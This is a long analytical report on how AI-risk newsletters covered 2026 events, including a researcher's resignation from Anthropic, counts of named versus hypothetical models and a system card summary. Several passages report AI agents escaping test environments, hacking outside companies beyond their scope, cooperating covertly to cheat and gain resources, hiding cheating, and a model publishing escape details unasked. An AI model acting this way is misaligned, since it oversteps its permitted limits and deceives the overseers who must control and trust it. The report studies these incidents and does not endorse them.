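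The most excited wording about AI risk in September 2026 came from writers who usually cover something else. Jack Hopkins, who writes a newsletter about American politics, told his subscribers in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026) that the researcher "blew a hole in the side of the AI industry" and that Anthropic's failure to deny his claims "should stop you cold". Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, went further in his response to Hubinger's post. His headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented the fear Hubinger had expressed as a threat.

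### Do they ask readers to act?

Writers at MIRI openly call for action. In a post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked its first anniversary by offering 1,000 free electronic copies for readers to pass on, and wrote that "we need all hands on deck". Bensinger and colleagues instead asked governments for "a sufficiently aggressive policy response".

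Merchant also wants a movement, but one against the AI companies. He told readers that they can stop a "predatory, profiteering, and extractive form of AI" if they want to. His call to action is about as strong as MIRI's, although the two disagree completely about extinction. Lambert asks for less. He wants AI companies to share more about their models so more scientists can study them, and he wants the law to punish a company whose AI commits a crime, even an unintended one.

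Transformer is more restrained. Its staff say they give "decision makers" what they need to "anticipate and steer" the effects of AI. They assume that readers will act but let them choose the direction. Mowshowitz is a participant as well as a commentator. He thanks the people who are "rallying to fight the good fight" and says that others trust him to distribute large amounts of money to causes he believes in. The Center for AI Safety rarely tells newsletter readers to do anything, but it campaigns in other ways, such as its statement against Anthropic.

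### One event, several treatments

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, who had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the leading companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Hubinger, his former colleague, replied that Coxon was right, that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe.

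Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Fortune (2026) reported that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. The coverage is a good test of tone because the argument had hardly changed and everyone was looking at the same few paragraphs.

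*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the resignation in the AI Safety Newsletter a week after it happened. Newton and Merchant had each published a column within four days. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* was written for professionals. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has worked towards human-level AI for decades, gave a hostile account on his Substack in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026).

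| Writer | Headline | On extinction | What readers should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiscott and Hendrycks | "Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye" | Coxon's concern, with no estimate of their own | Public attention has surged, and company heads now want a slowdown |
| Newton | "The AI safety vibe shift" | A serious possibility, with no estimate of his own | The public and some in Congress are starting to recognise a real danger |
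| Merchant | "The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'" | It will not happen | People should worry about the companies, and can stop them |
| The Rundown AI | "Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message" | Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings | Anthropic may be unable to control future AI |
| Goertzel | "Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook" | A "doomer" belief | An organised group staged the story |

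Hiscott and Hendrycks were the most neutral of the five. They attributed the fear of extinction to Coxon and presented the rise in attention as the news. They also mentioned that the heads of the AI companies had called for a slowdown, which made the worry seem respectable, but they did not argue that it was correct. They used much more loaded verbs in November, when they wrote about a statement the Center itself had organised.

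Newton was more personal. He admitted that the post had made little impression on him at first, since he had heard the same from people in the industry for years, and attributed this to "the bubble I inhabit". He also noted that Hubinger had voiced the same fear in a 2022 talk, before Claude existed. Newton's opinion shows in single words. He wrote that the public seems ready to "acknowledge" the risks of superhuman intelligence, which implies that they are real. After quoting Senator Bernie Sanders on companies losing control of a technology "with potentially cataclysmic results", he added that Sanders had said this "accurately". A reader could easily miss both words, because the rest of the column reads as ordinary reporting on Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence and a Senate investigation into OpenAI.

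Merchant had the most difficult case to make, because he thought the claim that AI could cause extinction was false but that its effects might be good. He wrote in his subtitle that the idea "may help fuel the movement" against the AI companies. He accused the industry of "doom marketing", or talking up the danger to persuade investors, customers and governments that the technology is powerful. He wrote that people should instead fear companies building systems for surveillance and for replacing workers. The next day, in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*, Merchant (2026) used the companies' words against them. Whether or not the danger was real, he could ask why anyone who saw even a small chance of "a genocide on the human race" would go on building.

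Mowshowitz covered the resignation briefly in his weekly update and promised a longer post. He treated it as the moment when people who had privately believed AI might well kill everyone at last felt able to say so. Merchant also thought public opinion had suddenly moved, but he thought people were picking up a story the industry had told for years.

Transformer's most useful contribution to the debate that week was Hashim's timelines of the three main incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments. Moody directed Techdirt's readers to them the day after Coxon's post. The timelines don't address extinction, but they show how long the companies took to notice and disclose each incident, which is the part of the story both sides can use.

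The sharpest disagreement about wording was over how Coxon's post spread. Goertzel described a "media manipulation strategy" by an ideological group that Coxon had belonged to before he joined either company, though he accepted that Coxon's fear was sincere. Lambert's account in Interconnects drew on some of the same facts. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day. Lambert suspected that Coxon had also asked advocacy groups to share the post. He called all this "opportunistic media coordination" and normal practice, and stressed that nobody involved had expected the post to spread so far.

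### How do researchers measure tone?

Scholars have measured the tone of AI coverage in large collections of news, but no one has published such a measurement for AI-risk newsletters. The simplest method, counting words from a list of positive and negative terms, takes little effort but doesn't capture who is saying what about whom.

Frame semantics is one way to study tone. A frame is a typical situation that a word calls to mind, including the roles in it. "Threaten", for instance, implies a source of danger and someone in danger. Software tags the frames in each sentence and identifies which words fill the roles, so a researcher can count how often AI appears as the danger. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, a 2024 paper by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund, combined this method with close reading. It covered more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles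 on the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, coverage of AI rose about tenfold, centred more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger.

Their data end in mid-2023, so they describe how the current debate started. They also cannot separate journalists' attitudes from the events of those months, such as the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google.

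In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos sorted the AI harms reported in news from 27 countries into six categories. Harms to society came up most, followed by legal and rights-related harms, harmful content and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks came fifth and environmental ones last, and the mix varied with outlets' political leanings. Someone who learned about AI from general news at that time would have read about extinction much less often than a subscriber to Mowshowitz's newsletter.

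Both methods would need changes to work on newsletters. A news article mostly reports, whereas a digest mixes reporting, opinion and long quotations. For example, Mowshowitz's Thanksgiving issue quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reaction to the latest AI proofs in mathematics, which is the same swear word four times in capitals. A word count would record this as strong emotion from Mowshowitz, possibly fear, when Aaronson was expressing amazement. Software would first have to remove quotations or attribute each one to its speaker.

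Sorting by type of harm would carry over most easily, because the same six categories can be applied to newsletter items and news stories. Coding frames would also work, and would pick up verbs such as "escape" that a list of emotional words might miss. Neither method measures how likely the writer thinks the harm is. A count of emotional words would rate MIRI's introduction as calm and Merchant's column as alarmed about AI. A better design would have two people read each item and record the writer's estimate of the harm's likelihood, the emotional wording and any call to action as separate items, then check how often the two readers agreed.

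*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that warnings about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The researchers wanted to build public support for regulating AI, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

Ten months later, Coxon's post about extinction drew more than 100 million views. That is compatible with the study, which measured willingness to act rather than attention. Coxon was also an insider giving up his job, which is hard to reproduce in a test message, and he posted after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies. But the study does suggest that newsletter writers who want readers to act may get further with nearer harms, as Merchant assumes.

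### The sceptics' case and the replies

Narayanan and Kapoor, of AI as Normal Technology, have argued that estimates of the probability of extinction can't guide policy. There are no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate a probability, so they regard the estimates as subjective judgments expressed as percentages. In the essay that gave their newsletter its name, they also argue that businesses and governments adopt new technology slowly, and would not hand important decisions to an AI system until it had proved reliable in less important ones. They therefore expect that a system that pursued the wrong goal would fail early, while the damage was still small.

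Lambert argues in Interconnects that AI will improve itself more slowly than many researchers fear. They fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems until humans can no longer follow. Lambert instead expects "lossy self-improvement", in which each round loses something to bottlenecks. Today's models are superhuman at some tasks, such as mathematics, but weak on intuition and creativity, and people still have to decide where a company's money and computers go. He concedes that the researchers who fear an explosion have predicted AI's progress better than he has, but thinks this does not make their next prediction right.

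The risk writers' strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor draws on the events of summer 2026. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI's agents started breaking loose inside the company in May and reached the internet, were hacking other companies by July, and worked in groups to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July. Nobody had decided to trust the agents with access to other companies' computers. If developers can lose control of a system during testing, the gradual earning of trust that Narayanan and Kapoor describe doesn't protect anyone at that stage.

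Lambert drew a more comforting lesson from the same events. He thought the agents had been trying to finish their assigned tasks in ways nobody knew they could, and he called this "a huge win" because they were roughly doing as they were told. One of his readers disagreed in a long comment, quoting a report by METR and Redwood Research, according to which the agents knew that hacking Hugging Face was "out of scope" and seldom let their hesitation stop them. The reader added that obedience is no protection, because someone will eventually give any widely used system a badly worded or malicious instruction.

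The reader has the stronger argument, since a system that breaks a limit it has recognised is not simply doing what it was told. The incidents also count against Merchant's claim that AI systems do harm only because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". Lambert blames companies that were too busy competing to watch their own models. Ordinary security and supervision could fix much of that, and Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend roughly the same. The summer's events weakened the argument that AI will stay within the limits people set, but they did little to show how a loss of control would kill everyone.

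Other sceptics care more about who gains from the extinction story. In AI Panic, Weiss-Blatt blames the safety movement and its donors. Philip Ball blames the companies, and the subtitle of his essay for the British magazine Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the story as "imposed by the AI industry itself". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarised the critics' view of the motive, that frightening talk raises a company's valuation and invites regulation that would benefit only the companies already in the lead.

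The version with the most history is *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an essay by AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 dealt with proven harms and did not list the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning from that May's open letter, then praised the voluntary rules that large AI companies had designed. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

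This order of events fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since governments had other reasons to soften the Act. The essay also describes the open letter as the work of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but so did Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues call the three most cited living scientists in AI. Hinton had already left Google. Since then, the people who warn of extinction have backed measures much stricter than voluntary rules, and Sanders's bill would ban companies from developing superintelligence.

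Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he answered the charge of marketing by telling reporters, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The reporters added that they had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Hubinger's 2022 talk is further evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic had no product to sell at the time.

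This evidence is enough to clear Coxon and Hubinger of bad faith, but it doesn't answer Merchant's complaint that the industry uses the idea of doom to impress people. A company can do that with the sincere fears of its own staff. Lambert suggests that sincere people could also be wrong. He finds that staff at the leading companies, Anthropic's especially, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. This is an insider's impression, and risk writers could answer that those staff see models months before anyone else does. One of the main points on which the two sides differ is whether closeness to the technology makes someone a better or worse judge of it, and neither has a good way to settle it.

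### Did the tone change between 2023 and 2026?

The audience changed more than the argument did. In 2023 the heads of AI companies were already saying that AI might kill everyone, and most people ignored them. Merchant thinks they were easier to dismiss as eccentrics when their companies were smaller and fewer people had seen the harm AI can do or the data centres it needs. By September 2026 millions of people were learning for the first time that AI researchers discuss their p(doom), and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called the result an "online panic". At The Algorithmic Bridge, another newsletter about AI, the writer heard from friends and relatives asking about Coxon's post. Hopkins devoted a whole issue of a politics newsletter to it.

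The evidence risk writers use also changed. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's example of a dangerous AI system was ChaosGPT, an anonymous user's experiment. By August 2026 the newsletter's writers could put real intrusions in their headlines. The headlines became more alarming largely because the events did, while the body text stayed about as plain as before.

Mowshowitz has become more hopeful in one respect. He found Anthropic's prospectus scary in early November, but at the end of the month he was thankful that humanity did not yet seem doomed, partly because more people were now trying to prevent that. Yudkowsky and Soares opened their anniversary post "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". All three are still deeply worried, but they now write for readers who might do something about the risk.

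These are impressions from a small number of issues. A proper answer would need a sample of each newsletter from every year since 2023, with the three aspects of tone recorded separately. Lambert expects people who want faster progress to dismiss every safety concern as "doomer" delusion, and says there is now "a very narrow path" for someone who, like him, takes the risks of AI seriously but does not expect it to kill everyone.

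## How often do they discuss named models rather than hypothetical future systems?

Nobody has published a count of how often AI-risk newsletters discuss existing models versus hypothetical ones. Counting titles in the archives of five newsletters for this report gives a rough answer. Most titles concern laws, companies, people or general research. Among the rest, titles about real systems outnumber those about hypothetical ones in four of the five newsletters, though writers often leave the system's name out of the title.

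### What researchers have counted instead

Several studies come close to answering this question. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish articles about AI by whether their core argument concerned short-term risk, long-term risk or no risk, and most fell into the last group. From early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, articles on short-term risk increased sharply, while those on long-term risk increased modestly.

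This scheme doesn't separate real systems from hypothetical ones. One of the study's examples of long-term risk is an article accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. The article argues that techniques like ChatGPT are a small step away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. It therefore discusses both an existing product and a hypothetical system.

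*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a study of news in 27 countries, has the same limit because it sorted stories by type of harm. A journalist can report a present harm without naming the system that caused it.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) searched research papers using two word lists, one of general terms such as "language model" and "LLM" and one of specific model names such as BERT. Comparing the results shows which models researchers had in mind when they wrote about language models in general. This method would work less well on newsletters, because a writer can describe a real system as "OpenAI's agents" without using a term from either list.

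Counts of named models also depend on which products are popular. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked opinion on Reddit around model releases, using 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025. About 68% of the posts came from forums about OpenAI and its products. A newsletter writer who follows the public's interest would presumably name OpenAI's models most often.

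It is practical to count the contents of a whole newsletter. An appendix to *Dream machine* (2026), a book about AI in the creative industries, analyses 29 issues of a newsletter on that subject, with 1,388 articles (about 48 per issue) sorted by creative sector. The nearest equivalent for AI-risk newsletters is the blogger's tally of themes in Import AI, which didn't separate real systems from hypothetical ones.

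### Four kinds of item

Sorting newsletter items by the system they discuss takes four classes.

| Class | What the item is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A named AI model, or a named chatbot or agent that runs on one | "OpenAI Releases GPT-5" |
| B | Real AI systems, without their names | "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic" |
| C | AI systems that do not exist yet | "Superintelligence Strategy" |
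| D | No particular system: laws, companies, people, general research | "The RAISE Act" |

The named-model share is the number of class A items divided by the number of all items:

named-model share = A ÷ (A + B + C + D)

An issue with ten items, three of them about named models, has a share of 30%.

The model has to be the subject, so a story about "competitors to ChatGPT" is not about ChatGPT, and a company's name is not enough. A benchmark or experiment covering many models belongs in class D unless the heading names one of them. A title that covers several subjects goes in the earliest class that fits any of them. This rule tilts the title counts slightly towards named models, since a title about a new law and GPT-5 would count as class A.

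### One issue worked through

Issue 76 of the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, sent on 6 July 2026, has three titled stories. The first is about Anthropic's Fable 5, which the US government restricted in June over its ability to find security weaknesses and then allowed back. The second is about GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Both stories belong in class A.

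The third story is a borderline case. Its heading, "Recent Benchmark Scores Show Rapid Capabilities Improvements", names no model, but its first sentence reports Fable 5's record score on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects. Fable 5 completed 16.1% of them to a professional standard, about twice as many as the next-best model. The story then covers a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance and concludes that progress is speeding up. Its subject is a trend across many models, so it belongs in class D. That makes the named-model share 2 of 3 stories, or 67%. Classifying the third story by its first sentence would make the share 100%.

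The answer depends even more on what is counted. Issue 76 also has 19 short entries under "In Other News". One is about a named model and reports Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese company Alibaba tried to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges. Two are about real but unnamed systems, a Chinese security company's hacking tool and an "AI lawyer" that prepared an English court case. One, on the British government's scenarios for 2030, is about future AI. The other 15 are about no particular system, although one links to an article on what the restrictions on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 mean for Europe.

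Counting the short entries as items gives a share of 3 ÷ 22, or 14%. Moving both borderline cases into class A raises it to 5 ÷ 22, or 23%. The two stories about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 take up nearly half of the issue's roughly 1,600 words. The share for this one issue can therefore range from 14% to 100%, depending mostly on what counts as an item.

### The AI Safety Newsletter's titles, 2023 to 2026

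Titles are easier to compare over several years, because each issue has one. The Center for AI Safety (2026) lists its 2026 titles on its site, and a podcast directory, *Explore every episode of the podcast AI Safety Newsletter*, has most of the earlier ones. For 2023, the fullest titles are the ones the Center used when it cross-posted issues to a discussion forum. The table covers 81 of the 86 issues. It omits two from 2025 and three from 2023, including the first issue, whose forum title lists no subjects.

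| Year | Titles | A: named model | B: real, unnamed | C: hypothetical | D: no system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| 2024 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 2025 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 2026 (to 24 November) | 19 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 11 |

Over the four years, 7 of the 81 titles (9%) are about a named model, 7 are about a hypothetical system, and 13 are about real systems without naming them. The other two-thirds are not about any system. Judging by the titles alone, the newsletter is mostly about politics and companies.

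In 2023, the titles that named models were about ChaosGPT and Meta's Llama 2. In 2025, they were about Google's video generator Veo 3, GPT-5, and new versions of Gemini and Claude. In 2026, there were two, both about Fable, in issues 75 and 76 in June and July. Issue 77, "New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta", isn't counted because its title names only companies.

The yearly figures can mislead because the Center for AI Safety changed how it titled its newsletter. On the Center's newsletter site, 24 of the 28 issues from 2023 have only a number for a title, such as "AI Safety Newsletter #19", and none of the other four titles names a model. Using the site's titles alone, the share naming a model would rise from 0% in 2023 to 11% in 2026, but mostly because the Center started putting subjects in its titles.

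The forum titles of 2023 distort the count the other way, because each lists about three subjects and so has more chances to include a model than a title about one event. Issue 13, for example, covers "proxy failures", new competitors to ChatGPT and ways of prompting models to misbehave. By 2024 most titles had one subject, and the rest moved to a subtitle beginning "Plus". By 2026 the titles read like newspaper headlines, often with a verb.

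A fairer comparison counts all the subjects in the 2023 titles and all those in the 2026 titles and subtitles. The Center for AI Safety's online archive gives subtitles for issues 75 to 86, and the newsletter's feed and podcast listings give earlier ones, so 17 issues have both a title and a subtitle.

| Subjects | 2023 (25 issues) | 2026 (17 issues) |
|---|---|---|
| A: named model | 2 (3%) | 5 (12%) |
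| B: real system, unnamed | 4 (5%) | 8 (19%) |
| C: hypothetical system | 5 (7%) | 1 (2%) |
| D: no particular system | 63 (85%) | 29 (67%) |
| All subjects | 74 | 43 |

On this measure, which includes subtitles, the share of named models is about four times as high in 2026 as in 2023. Titles alone suggested almost no change, but some issues name models only in the subtitle. Issue 68 led with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and put GPT-5.2's solutions to open mathematical problems in the subtitle. Issue 81 led with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and put the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in the subtitle.

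The counts are small, so classifying a few subjects differently can change the result. Two of the 2023 subjects in class B mention a model by name as a comparison: the competitors to ChatGPT and "Google DeepMind's GPT-4 Competitor". The latter was Gemini, which Google was still building. Moving both subjects to class A would raise the 2023 share of named models from 3% to 5%, but the share would still rise by 2026.

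The fall in hypothetical subjects is much less certain. It depends partly on 2023 titles such as "Reconsidering Instrumental Convergence", which refers to the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power and resources. Four other subjects could also count as hypothetical. Two are from 2023, a tournament forecasting AI risk and a proposal to ban AI agents. The other two are from 2026, an item on whether the threat of "AI betrayal" could deter governments and one on two open letters about the future of AI. With all four in class C, the hypothetical share would fall only from 9% in 2023 to 7% in 2026.

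### Four other newsletters

The other archives cover shorter or different periods, so they can't show which newsletters name models more often, but they show how much a newsletter's format affects its titles.

| Newsletter | Period | Titles | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Worry About the Vase | 9 to 24 April 2026 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Transformer (subtitles) | October to December 2024 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
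| Understanding AI | 2023 | 28 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Import AI | four issues, spring and late 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Mowshowitz has by far the highest share, 58%. Six of his posts are about Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7, and another title names the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. An eighth title, "AI #164: Pre Opus", is a joke about the wait for a release. His share is high partly because Anthropic announced two models in quick succession, and partly because he splits a release into several posts. He wrote three on Opus 4.7, covering its system card, abilities and welfare. If each release were counted once, three of eight subjects would be named models, or 38%.

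Counting only his weekly digests would give a much lower figure. Neither of the two from that fortnight has a title about a model, although the second's subtitle includes "the week of Claude Opus 4.7".

Mowshowitz named Mythos and Opus 4.7 in his titles during those two weeks, but the AI Safety Newsletter named neither in the titles of its two issues from around the same time. The Center published issue 71 on 10 April, the day after Mowshowitz's post on the Mythos system card. Its three main stories were about cyberattacks on AI companies' suppliers, a bill to halt data-centre building, and Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon. The next issue, on 1 May, led with research on AI wellbeing.

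Transformer's titles before 2025 were mostly dates, so they don't show how often it discussed named models. Hashim listed three subjects in each of nine *Weekly Briefing* subtitles from October to December 2024. Three of those 27 subjects (11%) name a model, almost the same share as in the AI Safety Newsletter of 2026. Two concern OpenAI's reasoning model o1, including "o1 self-exfiltration", meaning a model copying itself to another computer, and the third mentions a new Gemini. Another subject, Chinese soldiers' use of "Meta's AI", refers to a real model without naming it.

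Hashim later began naming each Transformer briefing after one story, so a model's name can appear in the title, as in "Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic" (July 2026). Transformer's 2026 titles would therefore name more models than its 2024 titles even if the briefings themselves had not changed.

Timothy B. Lee's Understanding AI (2023) gives a sceptic's view of the first boom year. It has 32 titles for 2023, four of which are reader invitations or other notices. Of the remaining 28, two name a system (Google's Gemini and Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project). Five refer to real systems without naming them, mostly driverless cars. Three more, about the driverless-car company Cruise and the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, count as company news.

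Only one of Lee's titles, "Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world", is about a hypothetical system, and he wrote it to reject the idea of a takeover. "The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats" may be another. Sceptics and worried writers can both have many hypothetical items in class C, so you have to read the text to tell which side a writer is on.

Import AI has the fewest model names in its titles, with none in issues 456, 457, 481 and 482. Only the title of issue 456, which begins with "RSI and economic growth" (RSI is recursive self-improvement), falls in class C. Four titles are too few to support a percentage, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that Clark's titles seldom announce launches.

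### Why titles and texts differ

Import AI's titles give a poor idea of its contents. The title of *Import AI 482* is about Huawei chips, drone detection and a national laboratory's benchmark. In the text, Clark reported that Opus 5 was the best model at improving software for Huawei's chips, ahead of GPT-5.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3. He also reported that only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably when researchers gave them a faulty simulator. Issue 481 names at least eight models, including Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, under a title about "AI sub-contractors".

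The number of model names per 1,000 words measures the difference. The count covers every mention of a model, including shortened names, but not coding tools such as Claude Code. The word totals are approximate.

| Issue | Words | Mentions of models | Mentions per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Newsletter 76 (July 2026) | 1,600 | 32 | 20 |
| Import AI 482 (late 2026) | 2,400 | 10 | 4 |
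| Import AI 457 (spring 2026) | 2,000 | 2 | 1 |

These issues come from different weeks, so differences in the news account for part of the gap. The Center wrote issue 76 during a dispute over two models, and its figure would have been lower in a quieter fortnight. A proper comparison would use issues of all five newsletters from the same week. Mowshowitz's digests would be the hardest to count because he quotes other people at length, which mixes their mentions of models with his own.

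The rate also rises when an issue repeats a model's name. Issue 76 names Fable 5 over and over, as any news story about one product does, but it and Import AI 482 each mention about six different models. Clark usually mentions a model only once, when listing someone's results.

Writers leave model names out of titles partly because new names mean little to readers. In September 2023 the Center for AI Safety called Gemini "Google DeepMind's GPT-4 Competitor" because most readers had heard of GPT-4 and few had heard of Gemini. In issue 77, the Center named OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta in the title and kept GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 for the story's heading. That story would be class B by its title and class A by its heading.

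Issue titles in the AI Safety Newsletter don't always show that an issue discusses named models. Issue 47, from February 2025, was called "Reasoning Models", a general term for models that work through a problem in steps before answering, but its lead story was about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Issue 35 was called "Lobbying on AI Regulation" but opened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Issue 60 was named after the American government's AI Action Plan and also had a story on ChatGPT Agent. No issue title in 2024 was about a named model, but one issue had a story heading that named OpenAI's o1, and another had one that named Llama, which Chinese researchers had used to make a military tool.

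An issue's text can also discuss hypothetical systems that its title omits. Clark ends most issues with fiction, which he never mentions in the title. The story in issue 482 takes up about a third of the issue and is a memoir from 2033, in which people must understand every machine invention before the machines may use it. Issue 457 has a shorter story from the viewpoint of a machine that steals computing power to make itself cleverer. In his summary of the old computer virus, Clark also suggested that a superintelligence might use similar sabotage to stop rivals from coming into existence. Both issues have titles about real research, but issue 482 devotes far more words to imagined systems than to any existing model.

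News stories mix named and hypothetical models in single sentences. After reporting METR's finding that GPT-5.6 cheated, the Center for AI Safety added METR's concern that "future models" might get better at hiding such behaviour. The story is about a named model and belongs in class A, but the cheating matters because of what a hypothetical system might do. The Center's *AISN #75* mixes the two across a whole issue, pairing the release of Fable 5 with Anthropic's call for an option to slow down or pause frontier AI development, which concerns models that nobody has trained yet.

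Writers who worry about catastrophe often treat a named model as evidence about later ones, so classes A and C are less separate in the text than in the titles. A count of subjects can't show how often writers do this, but a researcher could find out by marking, for each story about a named model, whether the writer draws a conclusion about future systems.

### Did real incidents replace hypothetical systems?

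Judging by the subject counts, real but unnamed systems seem to have replaced hypothetical ones. The AI Safety Newsletter's titles included "Rogue AIs" and "When Will AI Reach Human-Level?" in 2023, and "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic" and "OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks" in August 2026. At the 2023 rates, the 17 issues of 2026 would have had about two subjects in class B (real but unnamed systems) and three in class C (hypothetical systems), but they had eight and one.

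However, at most a fifth of the growth in coverage of real systems can have replaced coverage of hypothetical ones. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of named models rose by 9 percentage points and that of unnamed real systems by 13, a total of 22. The share of hypothetical systems fell by only about 4 points. The other 18 or so came from class D (laws, companies and general research), which made up 85% of the subjects in 2023.

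The order of events doesn't fit replacement either. Hypothetical systems disappeared from the titles in 2024, when only one title, on military AI, was about unnamed real systems. They came back in 2025, with titles on a new definition of AGI, an open letter against superintelligence, and "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that Hendrycks wrote with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. Class C seems to depend on what the Center and its allies are publishing or campaigning for at the time, and on how many real incidents there are to report.

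Four of the eight unnamed real subjects of 2026 came from three successive issues between 4 August and 1 September, when the news was full of the escapes from OpenAI and Anthropic. In some of these stories, the writers had little choice but to omit names, because the companies were testing unreleased internal models. The class B share might have been half as large in a quiet summer, so the 2026 figure reflects that summer's news as much as a lasting change in the newsletter.

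Some subjects that were once hypothetical later appeared as real events. The subtitle of issue 86 mentions "loss-of-control lawsuits" against AI companies. In 2023, writers on AI risk mostly discussed loss of control as a prediction, but by November 2026 people were alleging it in court. The lawsuits are in class D because a lawsuit is a legal event and the subtitle mentions no system. Moving them to class B would add one to the count of real systems but would not change the hypothetical count.

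## How do they cover a new model, and how faithfully?

Newsletter writers get evidence beyond a developer's system card sooner when anyone can use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Later that month it began selling Claude Opus 4.7 to the public, and users immediately began posting their own tests. It began selling Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it three days later to comply with a government order.

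### Claude Mythos: one article, one source

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, is 244 pages long. A day later, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, by Celia Ford, summarized it in about 1,100 words. Ford focused on a paradox in the card, where Anthropic called Mythos its best-aligned model so far but also the one that probably posed its greatest alignment-related risk.

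Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A skilled guide may be more careful than a novice but can still put clients in greater danger by taking them on more dangerous climbs. Ford concluded that caution and capability "tend to cancel each other out", which would leave the risk unchanged, but Anthropic wrote that greater capability can "more than cancel out" the extra caution. She also reported that Mythos was the riskiest model without including Anthropic's estimate that the overall risk from misaligned models was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

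The article describes several cases of misbehaviour, the model's apparent awareness of being tested, and Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave companies access to Mythos to defend their software. It includes no prices or users' reactions, since the public could not use the model. Everything Ford reports about Mythos's behaviour comes from Anthropic's card or its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day. The only outside commentary is Casey Newton's, on Glasswing.

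Anthropic had argued that its earlier models' good record was a reason to trust the new one. Ford, writing in Transformer, called this argument weak and pointed out that Anthropic itself now gave it less weight.

Ford didn't choose only the most alarming material either. She left out the card's account of an early version that broke out of a secured test computer, as a tester had asked, and then, unasked, published details of how it had done so. She also left out Anthropic's admission that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them, and that a new 24-hour safety check had missed the worst behaviour. That admission may matter more to Transformer's readers in government than any single incident.

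The card also contains some evidence from outside testers, which Ford could have used. In one test, evaluators gave Mythos a made-up record of itself undermining its own safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue undermining them. Anthropic published these results, but its staff did not produce them.

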